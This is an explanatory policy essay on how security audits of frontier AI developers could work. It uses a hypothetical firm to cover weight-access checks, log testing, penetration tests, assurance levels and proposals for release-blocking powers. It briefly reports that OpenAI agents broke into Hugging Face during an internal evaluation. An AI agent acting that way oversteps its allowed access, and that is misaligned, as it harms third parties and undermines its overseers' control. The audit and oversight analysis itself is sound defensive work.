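The auditor reads the written procedure for departing employees, the access policy, the contracts with outside firms and the reports on past incidents. One contract gives a testing firm five working days to tell Fenwick that an employee has left. Fenwick therefore can't be sure of keeping its 24-hour promise for that firm's staff, and the auditor can record this weakness before checking any logs.

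She then interviews the people who do the work, without their managers present. The administrator who closes accounts says she usually closes them on the afternoon someone leaves, and that one colleague covers weekends. A researcher mentions that his team keeps the password for its overnight computing jobs in a shared online notebook so anyone can restart a failed job. Neither arrangement is in the written procedure.

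Outside evaluators have had to negotiate for interviews like these. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private staff interviews, according to a Reuters story on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In November OpenAI announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the assessors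 can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

According to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would do limited harm in a compliance audit, where the auditor uses interviews mainly to learn where to look. Once she has seen the password in the notebook, she no longer has to rely on the researcher's account. A list of approved interviewees is a bigger problem, because the researcher who knows about the notebook might not be on it.

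Next, she checks the systems themselves. She compares the accounts that can open the weights with the list of people who are supposed to have access. Fenwick sets up an account for a fictitious employee and "dismisses" him at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and she times how long the account keeps working.

The auditor also tests the logs. An engineer opens a harmless file on the research cluster at 2.07 p.m., and the auditor checks that the log shows it. If it doesn't, a lack of suspicious entries from that cluster isn't evidence that nothing suspicious happened there. She also asks who can delete entries, because someone who can both open the model weights and delete log entries could steal the weights without being detected in the logs.

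### What a clean sample can show

The auditor picks 60 of the 240 people who left at random. For each one, she compares the hour the person left with the hour Fenwick closed their account. Fenwick closed all 60 accounts on time.

To see how much this proves, suppose that Fenwick closes a share *p* of all accounts late. The chance that a randomly chosen account was closed on time is 1 − *p*. If the population is much larger than the sample, the chance that all *n* accounts in the sample were closed on time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can reasonably rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that she can't rule out, called the 95 per cent upper bound:

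*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Records checked, all on time | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3 per cent |
| 60 | 4.9 per cent |
| 299 | 1.0 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of records sampled. Because Fenwick's sample is a quarter of the population, the exact bound is slightly lower than the one in the table. Even so, the auditor can't rule out that Fenwick closed as many as 10 of the 240 accounts late.

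This may be good enough for expense claims, where a few small errors cost little. It is not very reassuring here, because a thief needs only one open account. If exactly one of the 240 leavers still had access, a random sample of 60 would miss that person three times out of four.

The formula works only if the auditor picks the sample at random. She might also check people who were dismissed after a dispute or who left on a weekend, since those cases are more likely to go wrong. This is a good way to find faults, but she can't apply the formula to those cases to estimate how common faults are.

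### Checking every record, then attacking

Because the records are electronic, the auditor can check all 240 leavers. She writes a query that matches their names against the log of account changes and lists anyone whose account stayed open for more than 24 hours. It returns three names, none of them in her sample. A random sample of 60 had a 42 per cent chance of missing all three.

One is an engineer who left at 5 p.m. on a Friday when the colleague who covers weekends was on holiday. Fenwick closed his account 64 hours later. Another worked for the testing firm and quit 19 days before his account was due to close. The third is a researcher who apparently kept her access for a week.

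A second query checks whether the account's owner still worked for Fenwick each time someone opened the weights from a personal account. It finds no violations, so there is no sign that any of the three used their access after leaving.

If Fenwick's staff had written the queries, the auditor would have needed to read them closely, because one that left out contractors would have missed the tester. Queries also can't find what the logs don't record. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which is hard to detect and could have serious consequences.

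The audit therefore also needs a penetration test. As in the attack tests on banks, Fenwick's security team doesn't know the test is under way. The testers start with what a former employee might have kept. A researcher volunteers to play that role and gives them a copy of his notes, and Fenwick then treats him as if he had left. His login stops working within 40 minutes. But his notes contain the password for the overnight jobs, which still works from outside the office and opens a folder of checkpoints. Fenwick's managers have put a decoy in the folder, a file as large as a real model but full of random numbers. The testers copy part of it, and the security team doesn't notice for six days.

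The queries missed this because the password belongs to a program, not a person. Fenwick hadn't changed it for 14 months, and 31 of the 240 leavers had been able to read the notebook. About 13 per cent of leavers could therefore still have reached the weights. The failure rate estimated from the sample, below 5 per cent, was calculated correctly but covered only personal accounts.

The testers could also run a program with an AI agent's permissions in Fenwick's test environment and see which other machines it can reach. If it reaches none, they have ruled out only the routes they tried. The government-enforced regime that Mitch and colleagues outline includes independent penetration tests by the government, whose testers may know more about how hostile states attack.

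A developer may hire its penetration testers separately from its auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that the lead auditor must still see the testers' results. Otherwise, both could fail to check for AI-specific threats such as poisoned training data.

### Draft findings, reports and follow-up

The auditor sends Fenwick a draft with findings on the three late closures, the testing firm's contract and the shared password. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, but not to influence the conclusions. The auditor should record each objection and, where appropriate, include it with her answer in the final report.

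Fenwick shows that the researcher had postponed her last day by a week. The payroll and badge records confirm this, so the auditor removes her from the finding. Fenwick also argues that its promise covered only personal accounts. The auditor rejects this because the definition of access that both agreed to at the start includes any password.

Fenwick refuses to ask the testing firm for the logs from its own machines, citing a confidentiality clause. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as auditors of company accounts do. They suggest arbitration when the two sides disagree. At the least, Fenwick's auditor should write that she couldn't confirm compliance on those machines. If she wrote only that she had found no problems there, readers might think she had examined them.

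The final report should state the scope, anything left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and the recommended fixes. Brundage and colleagues want the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators to receive the full version. The company could publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

Fenwick's full report names the cluster, the folder and the notebook. Its public summary says that two people kept their accounts too long after leaving, that 31 people had left knowing a password that still worked, and that the auditor couldn't check the testing firm's machines. Fenwick changes the password before publishing, so the summary doesn't help an attacker.

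Developers and evaluators have disagreed over how much evaluators may publish. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic then announced for METR, the company can't veto METR's findings but can require it to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

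OpenAI has kept more control over the work of Transluce, a non-profit that is spending six weeks assessing the company's tests of model behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. In a security audit, a similar limit on publication could keep the public from learning that an unreleased model was poorly protected.

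The last step is to check the repairs. Under its corrective action plan, Fenwick replaces the stored password with temporary keys that expire after an hour, adds a second person at weekends, and renegotiates the testing firm's contract so that the firm must report departures the same day. The auditor returns after 90 days to run both queries on the latest leavers. The testers also try the same attack again, because the queries alone would not show whether Fenwick had fixed the more serious fault.

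### How much can a reader rely on the result?

Fenwick's auditor tested some of the logs, but she still assumed that the company wasn't deliberately deceiving her. Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high assurance level doesn't imply a high RAND security level, because an auditor could be very confident that a developer's security is very poor.

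| Level | Duration and access | Taken on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one AI system through a software interface, some internal documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company says | Tests of this system found no glaring problems | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | In the areas examined, practice matches policy | By mid-2026, with investment |
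| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Serious gaps and most attempts to hide them would have come to light | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering, tests of the hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | The company complies, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

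An AAL-1 auditor might read Fenwick's procedure for departing staff, interview the head of security and accept a signed statement that staff follow the procedure. Fenwick's audit was closer to AAL-2, because the auditor relied mainly on records and tests. An AAL-3 auditor could watch account closures throughout the year and would have the right to look at the notebook without waiting for someone to mention it. At AAL-4, the auditor would also consider whether Fenwick had altered its logs or was hiding a cluster.

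Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI now, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the most advanced developers might include any company that, in the past year, had a system within three months of the best available. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but acknowledge that work at this level wouldn't be thorough enough to count as an audit in some other fields. An auditor who relies mostly on the company's statements can find contradictions in the documents, but probably wouldn't have found Fenwick's password.

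It is uncertain when AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits will become possible, and both depend on heavy investment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is showing that the auditor has seen everything important. To rule out a large hidden training run at AAL-3, for instance, the auditor would need a reliable account of how the company used its computing power. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

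METR's work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-3. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access", which Brundage and colleagues list as one way to monitor a company continuously. However, Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models off limits, while an AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, and METR's team has only six people. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A security audit would add to that work.

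### Keeping the auditor from becoming a way in

The auditor's files are a target for hackers, like the security plans that chemical sites filed with the US government. If the auditor works for several developers, stolen files could help hackers attack all of those companies.

The auditor can avoid much of this risk because she rarely needs the weights to find out who can copy them. Access lists and logs are usually enough. She can identify a copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Two identical files have the same hash, and nobody can rebuild the model from the hash. People who test a model's behaviour often need more access. OpenAI's assessors may receive checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer that hires one firm for both jobs should therefore give this extra access only to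 the firm's model testers.

The simplest way to protect a developer's secrets is to make auditors work on its premises and computers. METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware and office space, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols. But if an auditor can't take evidence away, other people will find it harder to check her conclusions later. She may also be unable to use her own software. If she works on a company laptop, the company can see which files she opens and guess what she will ask for next. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that protect the developer's secrets and also stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests.

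Developers can also insist on background checks, which take time and leave fewer auditors to choose from. US export controls may also keep foreign nationals from seeing some information. If the developer does the vetting, it could reject an auditor for being too critical. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A government agency could do the vetting instead. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government vetting programmes for their own staff, and the same programmes might cover auditors.

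Another method is to divide the secrets among auditors so that none of them sees everything. Companies planning a merger do something similar with "clean teams", which read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. At Fenwick, one auditor might examine the procedure for departing staff and another the research cluster, and both might miss that former staff still knew a password that gave access to the weights. A lead auditor who saw both parts could make the connection, but she would also be the most valuable target for bribery.

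Technical methods can limit what auditors see. Fenwick could run the auditor's query on its own computers and give her only the number of late closures, but she would have to trust that it had run the query correctly on the full data. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer her test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

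A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, Fenwick could prove to the auditor that nobody on its list of leavers has an open account, without showing the list of leavers or the list of accounts. However, the proof would establish only the claim that someone had chosen to test, and wouldn't show that the lists were complete. Fenwick could have produced this proof with the shared password still in use. Brundage and colleagues say that these proofs still need too much computing power for practical use at scale.

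Auditors will be unable to see some information under any of these arrangements. Besides its models' architecture, Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged information from METR. An auditor checking who can copy weights has little need for customer data, but privileged information could be very important if, for example, the company's lawyers had investigated a theft by a former employee. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch.

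An auditor can at least tell readers what she wasn't allowed to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Fenwick's auditor asked for logs from 12 systems and received them from only 9, a reader who knew which 3 were missing could judge whether the weights might have left through one of those systems.

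## When would the audit take place, and could it stop a release?

A "pre-deployment" security audit held shortly before a model's public release would come late, because the weights exist for months before then and a thief could copy them at any time. At a nuclear plant, the serious danger begins when the operator loads fuel, so the law requires approval before that step, but an AI model has no single moment when the serious danger begins.

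Suppose Fenwick starts training a model on 1 February. By mid-April the checkpoints are good enough to be worth stealing. Training ends on 20 June, staff start using the model for their own work on 1 July, and Fenwick releases it on 1 October. If the auditor finishes in the last week of September, the weights will already have been on systems that nobody outside the company has examined for more than five months.

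### Before training, internal use or release

| Gate | What an auditor could catch | What she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Weak protection on the cluster that will hold the weights | Dangers that depend on what the model turns out to be able to do |
| Before internal use | Too many staff with access, or a model whose permissions let it reach other systems | Theft during training |
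| Before release | Weak protection on the servers that customers will use | Theft or damage in the months before |

An audit that the developer must pass before training comes early enough to prevent theft of the model, because the auditor can check the access list, the cap on outgoing data and the logs while the cluster still holds nothing valuable. On a new cluster, she can test only readiness, as examiners do at a bank that hasn't opened. Deciding how much security to require is harder, because that depends on how dangerous the model will be. The developer can estimate this from the computing power it plans to use. If the estimate is too low, the developer may discover partway through training that the model needs protection the building can't provide.

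Requiring a model to pass an audit before internal use would catch problems that start when hundreds of researchers get access and let the model run code on company machines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House that would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. Even an audit before internal use could come too late to prevent harm during a model's first tests. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, and a developer needs such evaluations to show that a model is safe to use. Someone would therefore have to check the test environment before the dangerous tests begin.

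A law can easily fail to cover this stage. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

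Requiring developers to pass an audit before release is the easiest option to enforce, because the release is public and the developer wants the revenue. It is also the last chance to stop a developer from publishing the weights, which can't be undone. But refusing a release does little to fix poor security. If an auditor found that 31 former employees still knew a working password for Fenwick's checkpoints, a ban on selling the model would prevent new copies on the servers that customers use, but the former employees could still access the existing checkpoints. To protect those, a regulator would need the power to make Fenwick cut off access, move the weights or stop training.

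### Can audits keep up with releases?

Brundage and colleagues expect a limited audit (AAL-1) to take weeks to a few months, and a moderate one (AAL-2) to take months. Competitors can release a new model in less time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and by 21 July *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) was covering the stir over Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

If Fenwick released a model every two months and an audit took four months, it would release two models during each audit. Requiring a separate audit for each model would limit it to three releases a year, unless two audit teams worked at once and questioned the same engineers.

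A security audit doesn't have to be repeated in full for each model, because Fenwick's login system and its procedure for departing staff protect every model on the cluster. A regulator could therefore certify the organisation and add a shorter check for each model. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a version of this in a framework for a National AI Charter Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies would need a charter, renewed every 10 years, and that high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Ten years is far too long to rely on a security finding, although the framework also provides for ongoing oversight. Mitch and colleagues suggest a period such as two years for developers that serve the federal government, with a reassessment after major model updates.

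### What should reopen an audit?

A certificate for the organisation needs a list of changes that would trigger a new review. Most proposals concentrate on changes to the model. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026, would require a government review before a model's first release and again after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, is more specific. A developer would have to publish a new system card, which summarises a model's tests and risks, when a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than anything the developer has deployed before. It would also have to publish one when a model has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model that was at least about as capable. A regulator could use the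 same two conditions to decide when a model needs another examination.

Conditions like these would miss security changes that don't involve a new model. If Fenwick moved its existing weights to a rented cluster, the model would be no more capable than before, but the auditor's findings about the old cluster would be of little use. The card industry and the power grid already have rules for such cases. For an AI developer, the list might include:

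- a new site or cloud company that holds weights
- a new login system
- a large increase in the number of people who can copy the weights
- a serious security incident
- a model that needs a higher security level

Routine software updates would have to stay off the list, as they do for grid operators, or the audit would never end.

The auditor can also write an expiry condition into her report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. For Fenwick, she might write that the conclusion holds only while the weights stay on two named clusters and no more than 60 people can copy them, and that it expires on 30 June 2028 at the latest. If the access list grew to 61 in March, Fenwick would have to tell the auditor, who could examine that change without repeating the whole audit. This works only if someone notices the change, which is an argument for continuous monitoring.

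Some monitoring takes little effort. For example, the query that found Fenwick's late account closures could run every night. Under the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues describe, developers would also report serious incidents within 72 hours, submit the results of regular network scans, and state each quarter how quickly they had detected and responded to attacks. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. But the nightly query would have missed the shared password, so testers would still need to attack the systems from time to time.

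The White House has so far set a deadline that isn't tied to any release. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline doesn't cover when the first audits must be finished.

### RAND's three regimes

An audit's timing matters less if a developer faces no consequences for failing it. Mitch and colleagues devise three compliance regimes for AI developers and rate each one.

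| | Government-enforced standards | Approval for federal use | Industry certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that choose to join |
| Who runs it | A new institute in the Commerce Department | An AI branch of FedRAMP | A consortium of developers |
| What sets the level of security | Computing power used in training | Sensitivity of the government's data | One set of rules for all members |
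| After a failure | Repair deadlines, fines, a halt to training or deployment | Repair plan, then suspension or loss of approval | Repair plan, then loss of the certificate and public disclosure |
| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium to low |
| Likely compliance | High | Medium | Medium to low |
| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low to moderate |

The government-enforced regime has three tiers, based on the number of operations used to train a model. Above 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have to defend the model against hostile states and undergo regular audits and government penetration tests. For models between 10²³ and 10²⁶, the developer would have to meet a basic set of controls and have a yearly audit. Below 10²³, it would register its models, meet the basic controls and certify its own compliance. The middle tier would include GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with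 roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so a start-up with a model weaker than today's free ones could need a yearly audit.

A developer that failed an audit would get a corrective action plan, with deadlines such as 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones, and would report its progress to the regulator every month. If it didn't fix the failures, it would be fined. The suggested fines range from $100,000 for a documentation gap to $10 million for a systemic failure, plus perhaps $5 million for each day the failure continued. To protect small companies, Mitch and colleagues would cap the total at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2 per cent.

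For a company with $1 billion in revenue, the cap on fines would be $20 million, which a critical violation would reach after two days. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its cap of $400 million after 78 days. Once fines reached the cap, the regulator would have to rely on its other power, which is to temporarily halt training or deployment for severe or repeated violations. It might have to order a halt even before the 30-day repair deadline, because that is a long time to leave a critical fault open.

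Under approval for federal use, an agency couldn't use a model until the programme had authorised its developer. A developer that lost its approval could still sell the same model outside the federal government. The government could set up the programme fairly quickly through existing purchasing rules. Models that handle personnel records would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3, those that handle law enforcement data SL4, and those that handle secret intelligence SL5. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, so there might be no approved developers in the top category at first.

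The industry certificate gives outsiders the least power over a developer, but Mitch and colleagues think that companies may comply more willingly with rules they helped write, and that their engineers might find cheaper ways to get the same protection. Government rules could encourage a checklist mentality, and officials may lack the expertise to keep them up to date. These ratings are informed judgements based on other industries and expert interviews, because there was no AI regime of this kind to measure.

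### Proposals to test models before release

Other proposals focus on the model itself. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under the SEC's supervision.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whichever country it came from. Less capable models would be exempt. The body would update its tests about every quarter and eventually write its own without the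 developers' help, so that they couldn't tune their models to the questions. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

A voluntary start would give the body time to find bad tests before a wrong result could keep a product off the market. It would also let developers skip the review or ignore the result, and Hassabis doesn't say when the tests would become compulsory. He told Axios that he would ideally like the body running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Security plays a small part in his plan. The body would encourage developers to maintain strong cybersecurity and vet key staff, but a model could pass its tests even if its weights were easy to steal.

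OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint from June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test the model and its safeguards and could recommend changes, but it couldn't block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants certified outside assessors to periodically review developers' security and internal use of models, because governments may not learn enough from checks tied to releases.

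In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator who can't refuse permission is in effect part of a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule attached, rather than a gatekeeper. She accepts that publicity beforehand and liability afterwards may be enough for most risks, but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo. She also criticizes the deadline because the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests either giving CAISI enough money to finish on time or allowing a limited extension when it can't.

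The American AI Security Act is stricter but has the same weakness. Under the bill, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model and could take up to 30 more. If Fenwick gave the NSA access on 1 March, the review would be due by 31 March, or by 30 April with the extension. Fenwick would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but if the NSA hadn't finished by the end of April, Fenwick could release it anyway. A limited extension such as Khan's would therefore only delay the question of what should happen when an agency runs out of time.

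Anthropic's framework includes options for blocking a release. An agency could act if a developer hadn't completed the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evidence showed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Poor security alone isn't one of these grounds, although Anthropic would separately require a security programme and regular penetration tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting an agency that could block releases from its first day. The framework is more tentative and suggests that policymakers could begin with something lighter.

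By early December, Congress had three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary refuse a release. The Secretary could issue emergency orders under that act almost at once, but most of its other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. The third proposal is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act.

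### Should anyone be able to block a release?

The main argument for the power to stop a release is that competition makes voluntary promises hard to keep. A developer that finds a serious weakness a week before launch has to weigh fixing it against losing customers to a rival whose model may have the same weakness. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A rule that binds every developer removes much of the disadvantage of pausing, because rivals have to wait too. Fines are less reliable, because a company that expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model might pay $5 million a day in fines to keep it on sale.

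Even without such a rule, the US government has already halted access to a model. On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily restrict access by nationality, so it disabled both models. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

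The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared. Supporters of a formal power can point out that a written standard and a court hearing would be fairer. Opponents can answer that officials willing to act on an unpublished order might also abuse a formal power. Anthropic's framework is meant to limit this danger by restricting the agency to listed violations, requiring it to treat equally capable models alike, and giving developers a fast appeal. The agency might also have to ask a court to impose the penalty.

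The most direct harm from letting auditors block a release would be delay. A month's wait could keep a useful model from hospitals, or from security teams that want to find flaws in their software before attackers do. An audit of the organisation, completed in advance, wouldn't add to the wait, but a check on the model itself would. Nobody knows how long a reliable check takes, because no independent body with the authority to block a release has yet run one on frontier models. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. That is evidence of what voters would accept, but not of whether the delay would be justified.

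Small firms worry about the expense. Most proposals exempt them, and Anthropic's would cover only developers that exceed 10²⁵ training operations and have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A $1 million audit would cost 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion research budget. The security measures would cost far more, as would a long wait for permission. Khan warns that the requirements could act as a tollbooth just as a start-up reaches the frontier. How much they would protect established companies depends on where Congress sets the thresholds and who pays, which the OpenAI blueprint leaves open.

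Foreign competition is harder to answer. An American regulator can keep a foreign model off the US market, as Hassabis proposes, but it can't stop a company in China from training one or selling it elsewhere. If foreign developers are only a few months behind, American companies could lose their lead during long delays. But they could also lose it through poor security, since a rival could catch up by stealing the weights. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If it is, a rule that makes developers fix their security before they train more powerful models would help them stay ahead. The public evidence doesn't show how much theft is taking place.

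Critics also argue that the standards are too undeveloped to justify stopping a product. This objection is strong when the concern is that a model might escape human control or speed up AI research, because, as Khan notes, there is no accepted way to measure either risk. It is weaker for basic security, since an auditor doesn't need to settle a scientific dispute to check whether former employees' passwords still work. A regulator could therefore start with a short list of security failures that justify a halt, and add judgements about a model's behaviour once the tests improve.

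Finally, the regulator would need enough staff. Khan says an earlier draft of the House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects competing with the companies' salaries to be a bigger problem than the cost of computing. FedRAMP's backlog shows that an approval programme can fall behind when it is too small, but FedRAMP had to handle many cloud services. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, few enough that government staff might assess all of them directly. That would be harder if each developer released more versions or used more models internally, and nobody has yet measured how many people a single assessment would need.

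## Who would do the audits, and who would pay?

Government staff could assess a handful of frontier developers directly, but the Illinois law and the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act leave each developer to hire its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Suppose two firms offer to audit Fenwick. One is known for finding shared passwords, and the other finishes early and rarely reports anything serious. Fenwick's managers can pick the second firm without asking anyone to lie. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who reports bad news may still lose next year's contract.

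A developer can also influence the result by setting the audit's scope, or by hiring a firm that helped design the controls it will assess. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of both problems. The White House Accord, as she says, doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have their own work reviewed. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so stricter rules on who qualifies would probably bring it business.

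### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how this conflict affects audits comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, under rules that otherwise looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its certificate.

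*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and the team's longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the average price paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors said they had cut back on auditing because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

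The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Independent technical staff re-checked 20 per cent of the auditors' visits, without warning, by measuring the same pollutants in the same places.
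4. In the second year, they paid auditors for accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third to 52,500 for the most accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Auditors put 73 per cent of their readings for dust and soot just below the limit, but only 19 per cent of the re-checks fell in that range. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors.

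The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely their readings varied. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

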